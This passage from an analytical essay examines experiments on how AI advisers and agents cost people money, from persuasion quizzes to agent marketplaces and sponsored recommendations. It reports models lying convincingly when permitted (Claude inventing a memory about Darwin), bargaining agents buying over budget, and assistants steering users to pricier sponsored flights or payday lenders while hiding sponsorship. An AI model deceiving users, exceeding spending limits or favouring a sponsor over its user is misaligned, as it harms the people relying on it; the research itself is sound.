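The table combines three control tasks. The simplest is to ask investors what they expect back and pay them a little for accurate answers. The second is a version of the dictator game. The investor has the same money and the experimenter still triples what she sends, but the trustee cannot return any of it, so whatever she sends is a gift. People do send money under these rules, as *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) notes, so the basic game overstates trust. The third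 task isolates risk-taking. The experimenter replaces the trustee with a random draw that returns each amount as often as real trustees did, and tells the investor the odds.

The Minnesota Trust Game, used in *Twin differences in the Minnesota Trust Game relate to neural mechanisms of suspiciousness*, separates reasons for distrust. The investor can take a safe 10 dollars or let her partner decide. The partner then chooses between 20 dollars each and an unequal split that is bad for the investor. In one condition, the unequal split pays the partner 25 dollars, so he has a reason to betray her. In the other, it pays him less than 20, so he would lose money by betraying her. An investor who still takes the safe 10 dollars in the second condition either fears spite or cannot bear any risk.

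With an AI trustee, the experimenter also has to tell participants who receives the money it keeps. A participant has little reason to be kind to a program, but might give to a person on whose behalf it is playing. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States, in games with real payments. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with people, while the Japanese participants treated both alike. So if Americans send less money to an AI trustee, it may be because they care less about its payoff, not because they expect it to cheat.

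### A quiz with an adviser who may be lying

A quiz avoids most of these complications. The participant has to pick an answer and can't take a safe payment instead, and her attitude to risk doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) uses a quiz in a setup similar to Gneezy's deception game, with conversation added.

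In February 2025, the researchers recruited 1,242 Americans. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions about general knowledge and events of the following two weeks, such as whether a share price would rise. Some took it alone. The others chatted about each question with a partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. For each question, the software chose at random whether the partner should argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". In a follow-up experiment, the researchers used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories.

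| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human participant | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 (follow-up) | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Liu and colleagues found that Claude's false arguments lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, about twice as much as human persuaders' did. People gave the answer Claude argued for in 45.7 percent of these cases, but most of those answers can't count as successful deception, because people working alone were wrong about 30 percent of the time.

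The comparison with people working alone is flawed because they could move on after 20 seconds, whereas everyone with a persuader had to spend at least two minutes on each question. Some of the improvement from true arguments may come from having longer to think, and if so, the false arguments did more harm than the table shows. Comparing true with false arguments avoids this problem, because the same people heard both. The gap was 27.3 points with Claude and 15.6 with human persuaders.

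People who worked with Claude averaged about 69 percent accuracy across the two kinds of question, almost the same as people working alone. But they rated their confidence at 78.9 percent on average, compared with 66.5 percent for people working alone. The quiz didn't let them bet on their answers, but someone who invests more when she feels surer could lose a good deal of money if her confidence rose and her accuracy didn't.

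### What the quiz takers earned

Liu and colleagues state that persuasion directly affected quiz takers' earnings, but they do not report average earnings for each group. False arguments could not have lowered total earnings, because the payment rules fixed the total. Everyone received 5 pounds for taking part. The 50 most accurate of the 708 people who had a persuader received another 10 pounds each, as did the 25 most accurate of the 180 who worked alone.

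The average bonus was therefore about 71 pence with a persuader and 1.39 pounds without one, however well people answered, because the number of prizes per person differed. If Claude misled a quiz taker into missing a bonus, someone else would receive it. Chance also mattered, because some people heard more false arguments than others. At the average accuracy rates, a participant who heard seven false arguments from Claude and three true ones would get about 6.3 answers right, compared with 7.4 for someone who heard three false and seven true.

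If the quiz had paid 1 pound for each correct answer, someone working alone would have earned 7.02 pounds on average. Ten true arguments from Claude would have raised this to 8.24 pounds, and ten false ones would have cut it to 5.51. These calculated figures assume that people would have answered the same way under this payment rule. They might have been more careful, since most had little chance of finishing in the top 50 under the actual rules.

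### Learning to distrust the adviser

In the trust game, an investor sees after every round how much the trustee returned. The quiz takers learned the correct answers only in the debriefing, so they could catch a lie only by relying on what they already knew. Some apparently did catch lies this way. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points at the first question and shrank by about a point with each question after that. People became less willing to follow Claude when it argued for wrong answers, while the decline for right answers was too small to distinguish from chance.

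After participants had stayed at least 80 percent sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later advice 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference to later compliance, so the drop is hard to explain only by knowledgeable people both catching lies and needing less advice. Perhaps participants trusted Claude less because it had sounded so certain when it was plainly wrong. It used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than human persuaders did, and in the study's exploratory analysis this partly accounted for its success at persuasion.

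Some lies were elaborate, as when Claude denied that Darwin had sailed on the *Beagle* and claimed to remember this from a history of science class. Liu and colleagues take such results as evidence that safety training did not keep the models from deceiving people. But their instructions described the quiz as a role-playing game that the partner had agreed to, and explicitly permitted lying. A model that lies under those conditions might still refuse to help someone who openly describes a plan to swindle people.

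### The cost of relying on advice too much

An AI system's advice can cause a loss even when nobody lies. The system can be wrong by accident, and people may follow it despite having good reason not to, which researchers call over-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes over-reliance from trust, which is a state of mind, and points out that people may also rely on a system to save time.

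Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, tested reliance on AI advice in an experiment that paid participants according to their decisions. Participants followed the advice even when it contradicted the available information and their own judgement, often harming themselves and third parties. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, describes a similar pattern in research from the Wharton School, in which correct AI answers made people more accurate and wrong ones made them much less accurate.

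The size of the loss depends on what it is compared with. Suppose Dana answers 70 of 100 questions correctly on her own, and a chatbot gets 80 right. If she always follows it, she accepts 20 wrong answers but still scores 10 points more than she would have alone. If she already knew enough to recognise 8 of those 20 answers as wrong, she scores 8 points less than she would have by using the chatbot carefully. An experimenter who recorded only the cases in which the chatbot misled her would count 20 losses and miss the overall gain.

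Always following the persuader in the paid quiz would have been a bad policy, because the persuader argued for the right answer only half the time. The same was true of the fund advisers. A participant who is used to chatbots that are usually right may trust the advice in an experiment where the researchers have deliberately made it worthless. Her losses there may overstate how much trusting chatbots harms her in daily life.

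Experimenters need to count losses to third parties separately. If Dana follows a chatbot's bad advice when allocating someone else's money, her own payment may not change. An experimenter who measured only her earnings would then record no harm, even though the other person lost money and had no chance to question the advice.

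## Worse deals from AI negotiators and recommenders

A buyer can agree to a poor price and still be better off than if she had bought nothing, so a deal can't simply be marked right or wrong like a quiz answer. To judge how well she did, economists start from each side's reservation price, the worst price that side would accept.

### Dividing a surplus

Suppose Dana wants to buy a used bicycle that is worth 100 dollars to her. It is worth 60 dollars to the seller, who won't sell it for less. The 40-dollar difference is the surplus they can divide by agreeing on a price. At a price *p*, Dana gains 100 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 60.

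| Price | Dana's gain | Seller's gain | Dana's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $30 | $10 | 75% |
| $90 | $10 | $30 | 25% |
| No deal | $0 | $0 | n/a |

If Dana's AI agent pays 90 dollars, she is 20 dollars worse off than with a better agent that would have paid 70, 10 dollars worse off than with an even split at 80, and 10 dollars better off than with no deal. The seller gains whatever she loses by paying more. If the negotiation fails, she and the seller lose the whole 40 dollars they could have gained between them, although nobody has spent anything.

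Reservation prices are usually private, but in a laboratory the experimenter can assign them. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people, language models and statistical models assigned the same preferences. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of deals between firms and suppliers, uses a stricter benchmark, the outcome that perfectly rational players with the same private information would reach. A firm whose agent falls short of that benchmark has not necessarily lost by delegating, because its own staff might have done worse.

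### An office market run by agents

In December 2025 Anthropic set up a marketplace in which copies of Claude traded Anthropic employees' belongings. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 volunteers told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Anthropic used each person's answers to instruct a separate agent, which had a budget of 100 dollars. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. Afterwards the participants exchanged the goods and received their remaining budget as a gift card.

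Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants exchanged real goods and money in only one of the all-Opus versions, where agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. No participant had to honour a deal that Haiku had made, so the price differences between the models are hypothetical losses.

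For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. Participants in the real version made about 5.4 deals each, so a gap of roughly $2.50 per deal would have cost the average person $13 or $14. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. With Haiku, the weaker agent, the owner would have lost $27 to the colleague who bought it.

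Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Prices can't show what Haiku users lost by missing those deals, because the loss depends on the surplus from each deal. Prices also can't show whether an agent bought the right thing. For example, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

Participants showed little sign of noticing which model had represented them. They ranked their results from all four versions before learning which version was real. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. That split could reflect chance or a real preference for Opus, because with so few people the true share preferring Opus could be anywhere from about 40 to nearly 80 percent.

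Fairness ratings were almost identical, averaging 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). If the two ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, the average could hide a difference, because Haiku's sellers got too little while its buyers paid too much, and their ratings would cancel out. Anthropic is right to worry that people with weaker agents may not realise they are losing, but the evidence for this is thin. The loss would be even harder to notice outside an experiment, because a customer never sees the price another agent would have got.

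### Who writes the instructions

Agents whose users had asked for aggressive bargaining got no better prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices those users had set. By contrast, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, found that instructions matter a great deal. They had people write instructions for AI buyers and sellers, and compared the results with bargaining between people in the same setting. Outcomes varied at least as much when agents did the bargaining, and some people's agents did systematically better than others' against a range of opponents. Imas and colleagues call the ability to make an agent pursue one's own aims "machine fluency", and warn that differences in it could become a new source of inequality.

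The two results may not conflict. Anthropic tested one crude feature of the instructions, and it wrote each participant's instructions from an interview, which may have evened out differences in skill. In the other experiment, participants wrote their own instructions.

People can also lose by refusing to delegate. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), groups of people negotiated with help from a model that acted as an adviser suggesting moves, a coach commenting on the user's own moves, or a delegate negotiating in the user's place. The adviser was preferred by 44 percent of participants and the delegate by 19 percent, but only the delegate significantly increased the group's total surplus. With the other two, people often changed or ignored proposals that would have created more surplus. Nobody manipulated them into giving up these possible gains. They did so to keep control, and some may have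 thought that worthwhile. A larger total also doesn't guarantee that everyone gains. If a delegate raised the surplus on a deal from 40 to 50 dollars but got its user only 15, the user would do worse than with half of the original 40.

### Agents that overspend

An agent authorized to pay may exceed its owner's limit. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate with one another over real electronics, vehicles and houses, with no human participants. The buyer's agent had instructions to reject any price above its budget, and the seller's agent had instructions to reject any price below an estimated wholesale cost. The researchers tested five budgets for each product, from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no price could satisfy both limits, so the agents should have ended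 the negotiation without a deal.

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Agents exceeded the budget only when it was below the retail price, so the risk fell on the buyers with the least to spend. With the largest budget, some agents told the seller their budget and then accepted a price above retail.

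Whether overspending is a loss depends on why the buyer set the budget. If Dana sets a limit of 80 dollars for the bicycle and her agent pays 85, the agent has disobeyed her. But if the bicycle is worth 100 dollars to her, she is still 15 dollars better off, unless she needed the extra 5 dollars for something more important.

Zhu and colleagues also compared weak agents with strong ones. Weak buyers facing DeepSeek-R1 paid 1 to 2 percent more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when it bargained with itself. Weak sellers did worse, and GPT-3.5 got 14 percent less. The researchers describe this as earning 14 percent less, but the figure refers to the sale price, and profit could fall by far more. A dealer who buys something for 80 dollars and sells it for 94 makes 14 dollars. If her agent gets 14 percent less, she sells it for about 81 dollars and makes about 1 dollar. The average payment was about 1.4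 million dollars, so these percentages mainly reflect the houses in the sample.

All nine models are now old, and newer agents may rarely exceed a budget. Differences in bargaining skill could last longer, since Project Deal found them between two newer models.

### Flights at twice the price

A mistake by an agent that can pay without asking loses its owner money immediately, while a recommender's bad advice does so only if someone follows it. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton and the University of Washington, tested 23 models as travel assistants on a booking site, again without human customers. In its instructions, the site asked each model to favour certain airlines but did not require it to. The model then received a request for a flight from New York to Mumbai and had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price.

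Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers worded the site's instructions mildly so that a model could put the traveller first without disobeying them. A high rate shows that the model will favour the company over the customer when the company hints that it should.

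On average, the models recommended the dearer flight to 64.1 percent of apparently well-off travellers and 48.6 percent of poorer ones. The invented travellers differed in more than wealth, however. The well-off ones were often going to a concert or on holiday, while the poorer ones had family or housing emergencies. In a separate test that varied the traveller's stated wealth, most models still took it into account. For that test, Wu and colleagues defined the traveller's utility as

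*U* = *V* − *c*/*w*

where *V* is the value of the flight, *c* its price and *w* her wealth. By this measure, paying an extra 600 dollars costs someone with 5,000 dollars 0.12 units, and someone with 200,000 dollars 0.003. A count of dollars would treat the two losses as equal.

To turn a recommendation rate into a loss, the researchers would also need to know how travellers respond:

Expected loss per traveller = *r* × *a* × *d*

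Here *r* is how often the model recommends the more expensive flight, *a* is the share of travellers who follow that recommendation but would otherwise have bought the cheaper flight, and *d* is the difference in price. The simulation measures *r*, and the experimenters set *d*, but nobody knows *a*. If *r* is 50 percent and *d* is 600 dollars, the expected loss is 6 dollars when *a* is 2 percent and 120 dollars when *a* is 40 percent. The readers whom a chatbot steered towards sponsored books are a poor guide to *a*, because their books were free.

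Travellers who can see both prices may well refuse the more expensive flight. In another test, the traveller asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. When the models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, they concealed its price in 21 percent of cases on average and the sponsorship in 65 percent. Many travellers would therefore have known what the flight cost without knowing it was sponsored.

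### Asking for the cheapest flight

A replication, *Just Ask for a Table* by Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), tested ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the more expensive flight in 46.9 percent of trials and the OpenAI models in 53 percent. When the traveller added a short request to list all the flights in a neutral table and pick the cheapest acceptable one, the rates fell to 1 percent for the open-weight models and zero for the OpenAI models.

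The title overstates the table's effect, because the request also told the model to choose by price. Another version asked only for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and it reduced the rates to 2.4 and 6.5 percent. Maier and colleagues did not test a request for a table alone. Their results show that a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight will nearly always get it, but that doesn't protect someone who assumes the assistant is already looking for a good deal.

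The rates in the replication also depended heavily on which language model read the replies and decided which flight each one recommended. On the same replies from the open-weight models, the rate was 47 percent with GPT-4o as judge and 71 percent with the smaller GPT-4o mini. The effect of the travellers' requests changed little with the choice of judge, so that finding is more reliable than any single rate.

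Both teams also tested whether models would promote a harmful product. A user in financial distress asked for advice, and the model had instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. Nine of the ten models that Wu and colleagues tested recommended the lenders at least 60 percent of the time, while the tenth, Claude Opus 4.5, almost never did. In the replication, which did not include Claude, the two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000.

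Maier and colleagues present payday loans as an exception that users' requests cannot fix, arguing that someone in financial distress is in no position to compare offers, but they tested such requests only on flights. Their argument is plausible, though a request to list cheaper ways of borrowing might still help. They also counted a reply as promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even in a warning. They checked 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2 percent, but even if all 30 were counted correctly, the error rate could be as high as about 10 percent. At that rate, the models would still have promoted the lenders in most trials, but no simulated user took out a loan.

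### Leaving out the right question

An assistant can also steer customers through the questions it asks. Li's *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (September 2026) simulated a shop with two products, one of them sponsored, and customers with preferences fixed in advance. A model asked each customer one question. A separate recommender, which did not know which product was sponsored, then used the answer to choose a product.

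Suppose headphones B are more comfortable, while headphones A are better on a feature other than comfort or battery life. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. A customer who cares most about the third feature may truthfully answer "comfort", and the assistant picks B, although A would suit her better. A customer who cares most about comfort gives the same answer, and B does suit her. Someone who read only the conversation could not tell the two customers apart.

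Telling the questioner that the platform would benefit from one product, while instructing it to remain helpful, did not change the final choices. Explicitly instructing it to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's raised the share of sponsored choices from 40 to 70 percent. Of 40 simulated cases, 12 got worse and none improved. Wu and colleagues' travel assistants responded to a much milder instruction, but unlike Li's recommender, they had information about the sponsor when they made the recommendation.

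Li declines to draw conclusions about consumer welfare because the experimenter invented the preferences and the value of each product. The simulation shows that a one-sided question can lead to a worse recommendation even when the customer is honest and the recommender is neutral. It can't show how often this would happen to real shoppers, who might mention the missing feature without being asked.

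## How to decide that a choice was a worse deal

Li could call a recommendation worse because the simulated customers' preferences were fixed in advance. With real customers, an experimenter needs another benchmark. He can check whether another option would have paid more whatever happened, or whether the choice contradicts what the buyer earlier said the product was worth to her. He can also compare the choice with those of a control group, with the buyer's own choice once she knows the facts, or with an outside measure of quality, or he can measure how much she later uses the product. The same purchase can be a worse deal by one of these six benchmarks but not by another.

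### One shirt, six verdicts

Suppose Dana wants a black T-shirt and would have bought one for 12 euros. A chatbot recommends one in heavier cotton for 14, and she buys it. The experimenter then collects every fact he could want.

| Benchmark | What the experimenter finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dominated option | The shirts differ in fabric as well as price | None |
| Earlier valuation | Before shopping, Dana said heavier cotton was worth 1 euro extra to her | 1 euro worse |
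| Control group | Without the chatbot, 70 of 100 shoppers buy the cheaper shirt, so the average price is €12.60 | €1.40 overspent |
| Informed choice | Dana learns that the chatbot had orders to sell the dearer shirt, and turns down a swap with 2 euros back | Not worse |
| Outside quality | In a laboratory, the dearer shirt survives 60 washes and the cheaper one 40 | Better, at 23 cents a wash instead of 30 |
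| Later use | Dana finds the shirt too warm and wears it five times in a year | Worse |

All six findings can be true at once. Here the experimenter knows what Dana would otherwise have bought, which he normally couldn't, but that isn't enough to determine whether she got a worse deal. If he picks a benchmark after seeing the data, he can choose one that shows a loss or one that shows a gain, so he should pick it beforehand.

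Judging that a choice was a worse deal takes the fewest assumptions when the chosen option is dominated. In the fund experiment, we only have to assume that the investor prefers more money and cares about nothing else that differs between the funds. Greubel and colleagues point out that their ranking holds even under regret theory, in which people also care how their choice compares with the option they turned down.

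But the benchmark can classify a generous choice as a mistake. An investor who guessed which fund earned the bank or the human adviser a bonus could choose it to give a stranger £2.50, at an expected cost of less than 9 pence. Generosity can't explain the main result, because just as many investors chose the worse fund with the neutral chatbot, when nobody stood to earn a bonus. The more serious limitation is that most real products, like Dana's shirts, differ in more than price.

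### Holding people to what they said earlier

*The transaction test* (Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues, 2026) used each participant's own answers to construct an option that was worse for that person. The study asked 7,430 people in six European countries how much features of an entertainment package, including a promise not to sell their data, were worth to them, on a scale from nothing to "5 euros or more" a month.

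Each participant then chose between two packages with the same features, except that one protected her data and the other cost less but allowed her data to be sold to third parties. The researchers set the discount 2.50 euros below the value she had put on data protection, so the cheaper package was a worse deal by her own valuation. For example, if she had said 4 euros, she was offered 1.50 euros off.

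Choosing the worse deal breaks a rule that economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference. Someone who picks A when she could have had B should not pick B on another occasion when she could have had A. A participant who wants at least 4 euros for her data has in effect turned down 3.50, so she contradicts herself by accepting 1.50.

An earlier version of the paper, *Testing for Manipulation*, explains why such a contradiction could be expensive. Suppose she owns the protected package and gives up the protection for 1.50 euros. If she then pays 4 euros to get the protection back, she has the same package as before and 2.50 euros less. A trader could repeat this until she ran out of money.

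The argument assumes that she would pay as much to regain the protection as she would demand for giving it up. People often demand more for something they own than they would pay to acquire it. If she would pay only 1 euro for data protection when she has none, taking 1.50 euros off a new package is not obviously a mistake. The researchers reply that this gap is too small to explain their results, and that participants had a strong financial reason to be consistent. Participants knew beforehand that they would earn 5 euros if their choice matched their earlier answer and 50 cents if it didn't.

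The researchers randomly assigned participants to a plain screen or to one of several dark patterns promoting the cheaper package. One hid the terms on data behind three clickable dots. Another added an emotional message that began "Don't waste time looking for what to watch", and a third combined this message with a picture chosen to suit introverts or extroverts. Half the participants were paid to explain their choice, which slowed them down, and the rest lost money for each second they took. For each pattern, the table gives the rate with the plain screen plus the pattern's estimated effect.

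| Screen | Contradicted themselves, unhurried | Contradicted themselves, under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 38% | 45% |
| Hidden terms | 50% | 51% |
| Emotional message | 44% | 50% |
| Emotional message and picture | 48% | 51% |

Adding a page that asked people to confirm their choice made little difference. The dark patterns also did no more harm to people under time pressure than to others. Bogliacino and colleagues suggest that time pressure alone had already led many of the susceptible people to choose the wrong package, which left fewer for the dark patterns to mislead.

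More than a third of participants contradicted themselves on the plain screen, so the experimenter can't treat every contradiction as a sign of manipulation and has to measure the design's effect by the difference in contradiction rates between screens. Some participants may have made arithmetic mistakes, because one package showed its price for twelve months and the other for three. Switching which package had the yearly price changed the contradiction rate by 12 percentage points, as much as the strongest dark pattern did.

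Paying people for consistency also changes what the experiment measures. A participant who had come to care less about her data could still gain 4.50 euros by sticking to her earlier answer. The results are therefore better evidence of how much a screen stops people from carrying out a known aim than of whether it changes what they want.

In a second experiment, the researchers assigned each participant a value for data protection and paid them the package's value minus its price, so anyone who chose the worse package earned less money. On the plain screen, 36 percent chose the worse package, compared with 79 percent when terms were hidden. An emotional screen raised the share by 18 percentage points when it promoted the worse package and reduced it by 15 points when it promoted the better one. A researcher who measured only steering would have found two similar effects and missed that one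 of them increased participants' earnings.

### When the earlier answer is out of date

Using an earlier valuation assumes that it was accurate and that the person has learned nothing relevant since. Dana said heavier cotton was worth 1 euro extra before she knew that the shirt would last 50% longer. If the chatbot told her this truthfully, she had a good reason to pay more, but the benchmark still counts 1 euro as a loss. This is a bigger problem for chatbots than for the screens in Bogliacino and colleagues' experiments, because people often consult a chatbot to learn something.

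Valuations are also unstable when people have money at stake from the start. In a laboratory experiment in the earlier paper, 120 participants stated preferences between lotteries and then made 16 choices. Their payments could depend on either task. On the plain screen, they contradicted their stated preferences 37 percent of the time. Contradictions were more common when a participant valued the two lotteries similarly, which suggests that many reflected uncertainty about which one they preferred. A blue button with the words "I want to choose this" raised the rate by 6 percentage points, while a blue button without the words had no clear effect.

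People improved with practice on the plain screen, where the rate of worse choices fell from 41 percent in the first eight choices to 33 percent in the last eight. With the worded button, it fell only from 44 to 41 percent. Measuring a single choice might therefore understate the harm from an interface that people use every week.

A regulator who relies on the total number of contradictions can also overlook people who end up worse off. Bogliacino and colleagues defend their test with the case of a new offer that would suit most customers, many of whom keep the old one out of habit. Suppose the new offer is better for 70 customers in 100 and worse for 30. With a plain screen, 40 of the 70 wrongly keep the old plan and none of the 30 switches. The company then makes the new offer the default. Only 10 of the 70 now keep the old plan, but 20 of the 30 end up with a new plan they would have refused.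 Mistakes fall from 40 to 30, so the design passes the test even though it leaves 20 people worse off. Bogliacino and colleagues count this as an advantage, since banning the default would hurt more people than it protected. That is a reasonable basis for policy, but it means that a design can pass the test and still harm some customers.

### What an average can show about one person

Random assignment shows how a chatbot changes a group's choices, but not what any one person would have done without it. In the fund experiment, 64 percent of investors chose the better fund on their own, and 34 percent did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse one. In a hypothetical group of 100 investors who each face both situations, *h* is the number who would choose the better fund only with the chatbot, even though it promoted the worse one.

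| | Right with the chatbot | Wrong with the chatbot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 34 − *h* | 30 + *h* | 64 |
| Wrong alone | *h* | 36 − *h* | 36 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The experiment gives only the totals. If the chatbot helped nobody, it moved 30 people to the worse fund. But a chatbot that argues for the worse fund may still draw attention to the fees, and a few investors may then work out the right answer. If it helped 5 people, it must have harmed 35. At most, it could have helped 34 and harmed 64. Even if both groups had been right 64 percent of the time, the chatbot could have harmed as many as 36 people and helped 36 others.

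An experimenter can narrow the range by using what he knew about people before they got any advice, such as how much each investor had put in. Among those who had put in large amounts, 88 percent were right on their own, so the chatbot can have helped at most 12 in 100 of them. Applying the same reasoning to the smaller investors and combining the results gives between about 30 and 42 people harmed in every 100. (This calculation uses the published percentages and ignores sampling error.)

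Nobody can identify which investors the chatbot harmed. It misled between 45 and 64 percent of the 66 investors who used it and chose the worse fund, and the rest would have chosen that fund anyway. A court could not use these figures to decide whether the chatbot had more likely than not caused a particular investor's mistake, because the range includes values both below and above 50 percent.

Treating the control group's choice as the better deal also assumes that people choose well when left alone. Among investors with small amounts, only 28 percent chose the better fund. A chatbot that moves such investors to the better fund does harm by this benchmark, because most people like them chose differently. Bogliacino and colleagues make a related criticism of Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments on identity-theft protection, which compared how many people accepted the plan but did not assess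 whether it suited them.

### Turning cookie choices into dollars

Another approach is to ask what people would choose if they knew the facts. Salvi and colleagues tested this directly by offering readers the book or the dollar again after the debriefing. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) instead estimated the loss from a mistaken belief using choices about cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors.

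In the experiment, 563 Americans installed a browser extension that displayed a consent banner when they reached a new website. Participants visited 20 assigned sites, then browsed as usual for a week. The extension chose one of six banners at random for each site and, where technically possible, passed the participant's decision on to the site, so the choices had real consequences.

When a plain banner appeared during ordinary browsing, 61 percent of users accepted all cookies, 14 percent rejected them and 22 percent closed the banner without choosing. Hiding the reject button behind a settings menu reduced rejections by 9 percentage points, and hiding the accept button reduced acceptances by 43 points. Changing the order or colour shifted choices by about 4 points at most. In a survey, 52 percent of participants thought that closing the banner meant rejecting cookies, but on most American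 websites it means accepting them.

Farronato and colleagues converted clicks into dollar values in three steps. They first estimated how much people valued each option, in arbitrary units, from how often they chose it on different banners. The data fitted three types of user: acceptors (45 percent), who like the benefits of cookies; rejectors (18 percent), who strongly dislike tracking; and discerners (37 percent), who mildly favour accepting but are more willing to adjust the settings.

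Next they convert the units to dollars. Opening the settings menu takes about 4 extra seconds. For someone who visits 53 sites a week and whose time is worth $42 an hour, that adds up to about $2.50 a week. If she is a rejector, the nuisance of opening the menu is 2.65 units in the model, so a unit is worth about 95 cents. Accepting cookies everywhere makes her worse off by 4.96 units, or about $4.70 a week.

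Finally, they corrected for mistaken beliefs:

Welfare = ln Σ exp(*u*ₖ) + Σ *P*ₖ(*a*ₖ − *u*ₖ)

Here *u*ₖ is what the user thinks option *k* is worth, *a*ₖ is what it is really worth to her, and *P*ₖ is the probability that she chooses it. The first part is the standard estimate of what having these options would be worth to her if her beliefs were right. The second part adjusts that estimate for the times when the option she chooses is worth more or less than she expected. When a rejector closes a banner to avoid tracking, the calculation uses her belief to explain the click but counts the tracking that follows as a loss to her.

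| Dollars per user per week | Average | Acceptors | Discerners | Rejectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject button hidden, closing means accepting | 2.03 | 2.69 | 3.43 | −2.63 |
| Plain banner, closing means accepting | 2.65 | 2.92 | 3.63 | −0.12 |
| The same, and users know it | 2.89 | 3.10 | 3.73 | 0.60 |
| Plain banner, closing means rejecting | 2.58 | 2.66 | 3.28 | 0.91 |
| One choice in the browser for all sites | 6.63 | 6.94 | 7.01 | 5.03 |

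Only the differences between rows are meaningful. Replacing the common American banner, which hides the reject button, with a plain one is worth 62 cents a week on average, but $2.51 to a rejector. Correcting beliefs about what the X does adds 24 cents. The two plain banners with opposite defaults differ by only 7 cents on average, because rejectors gain about a dollar when closing the banner means rejecting, while everyone else loses a little.

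The dollar amounts are much less certain than the effects on clicks. Halving the assumed value of people's time would halve every figure in the table, including the cost of unwanted tracking, even though people would dislike tracking just as much. The large gain from choosing once in the browser comes mainly from saved time, and it assumes that every website would otherwise show a banner, which is not true in the United States. When asked directly, participants valued such a tool at $4 on average, close to the estimated gain of $4.60 over the common American banner, but the question was hypothetical.

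The model also corrects only one mistaken belief and treats people as otherwise informed. If someone accepts cookies without realising that a company will use them to build a profile of her health, her acceptance still counts as a benefit. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that wider gaps in knowledge may remain. Telling people more would not always solve the problem, because they may react to how they learn the facts, as some of Salvi and colleagues' readers probably did.

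### Laboratory tests and worn shirts

Quality can be measured independently, without asking buyers anything. The measure must cover what the particular buyer cares about, and the price must not affect it, as it may affect customer ratings. A wash test isn't affected by the price. But if Dana were buying the shirt for a nephew who will outgrow it by the spring, lasting 60 washes would be no better than lasting 40, and the test would not show that she had wasted 2 euros.

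Later use is a helpful measure because it reflects what people did after the chatbot's pitch wore off. It works best for things that are valuable only when used, such as a newspaper subscription. The Amazon refund rules used it to decide who probably hadn't wanted Prime. It fails for things people buy in case they need them. A smoke alarm that never goes off was still worth having, and identity-theft protection may have been too, even for someone whose identity nobody stole. Heavy use can make a bad choice look good, since a person may spend hours a day on a game she wishes she had never installed.

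How often someone uses a purchase also has to be compared with how often they would have used the alternative. Dana wore the 14-euro shirt five times, but if she would have worn the cheaper one only four times, the chatbot isn't the reason she has a shirt she rarely wears.

### Whether to overrule the buyer

An experimenter who uses any benchmark except the control group's choice may judge that Dana chose wrongly, by her own standards or someone else's. Economists disagree about when such a judgment is legitimate.

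Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge welfare from choices alone, even when people choose differently in different settings. Roughly, they count one option as better for a person than another if she never picks the second when both are available. If her choices conflict, they don't rank the options. But the analyst may discard a choice if there is evidence that she misunderstood her options when she made it.

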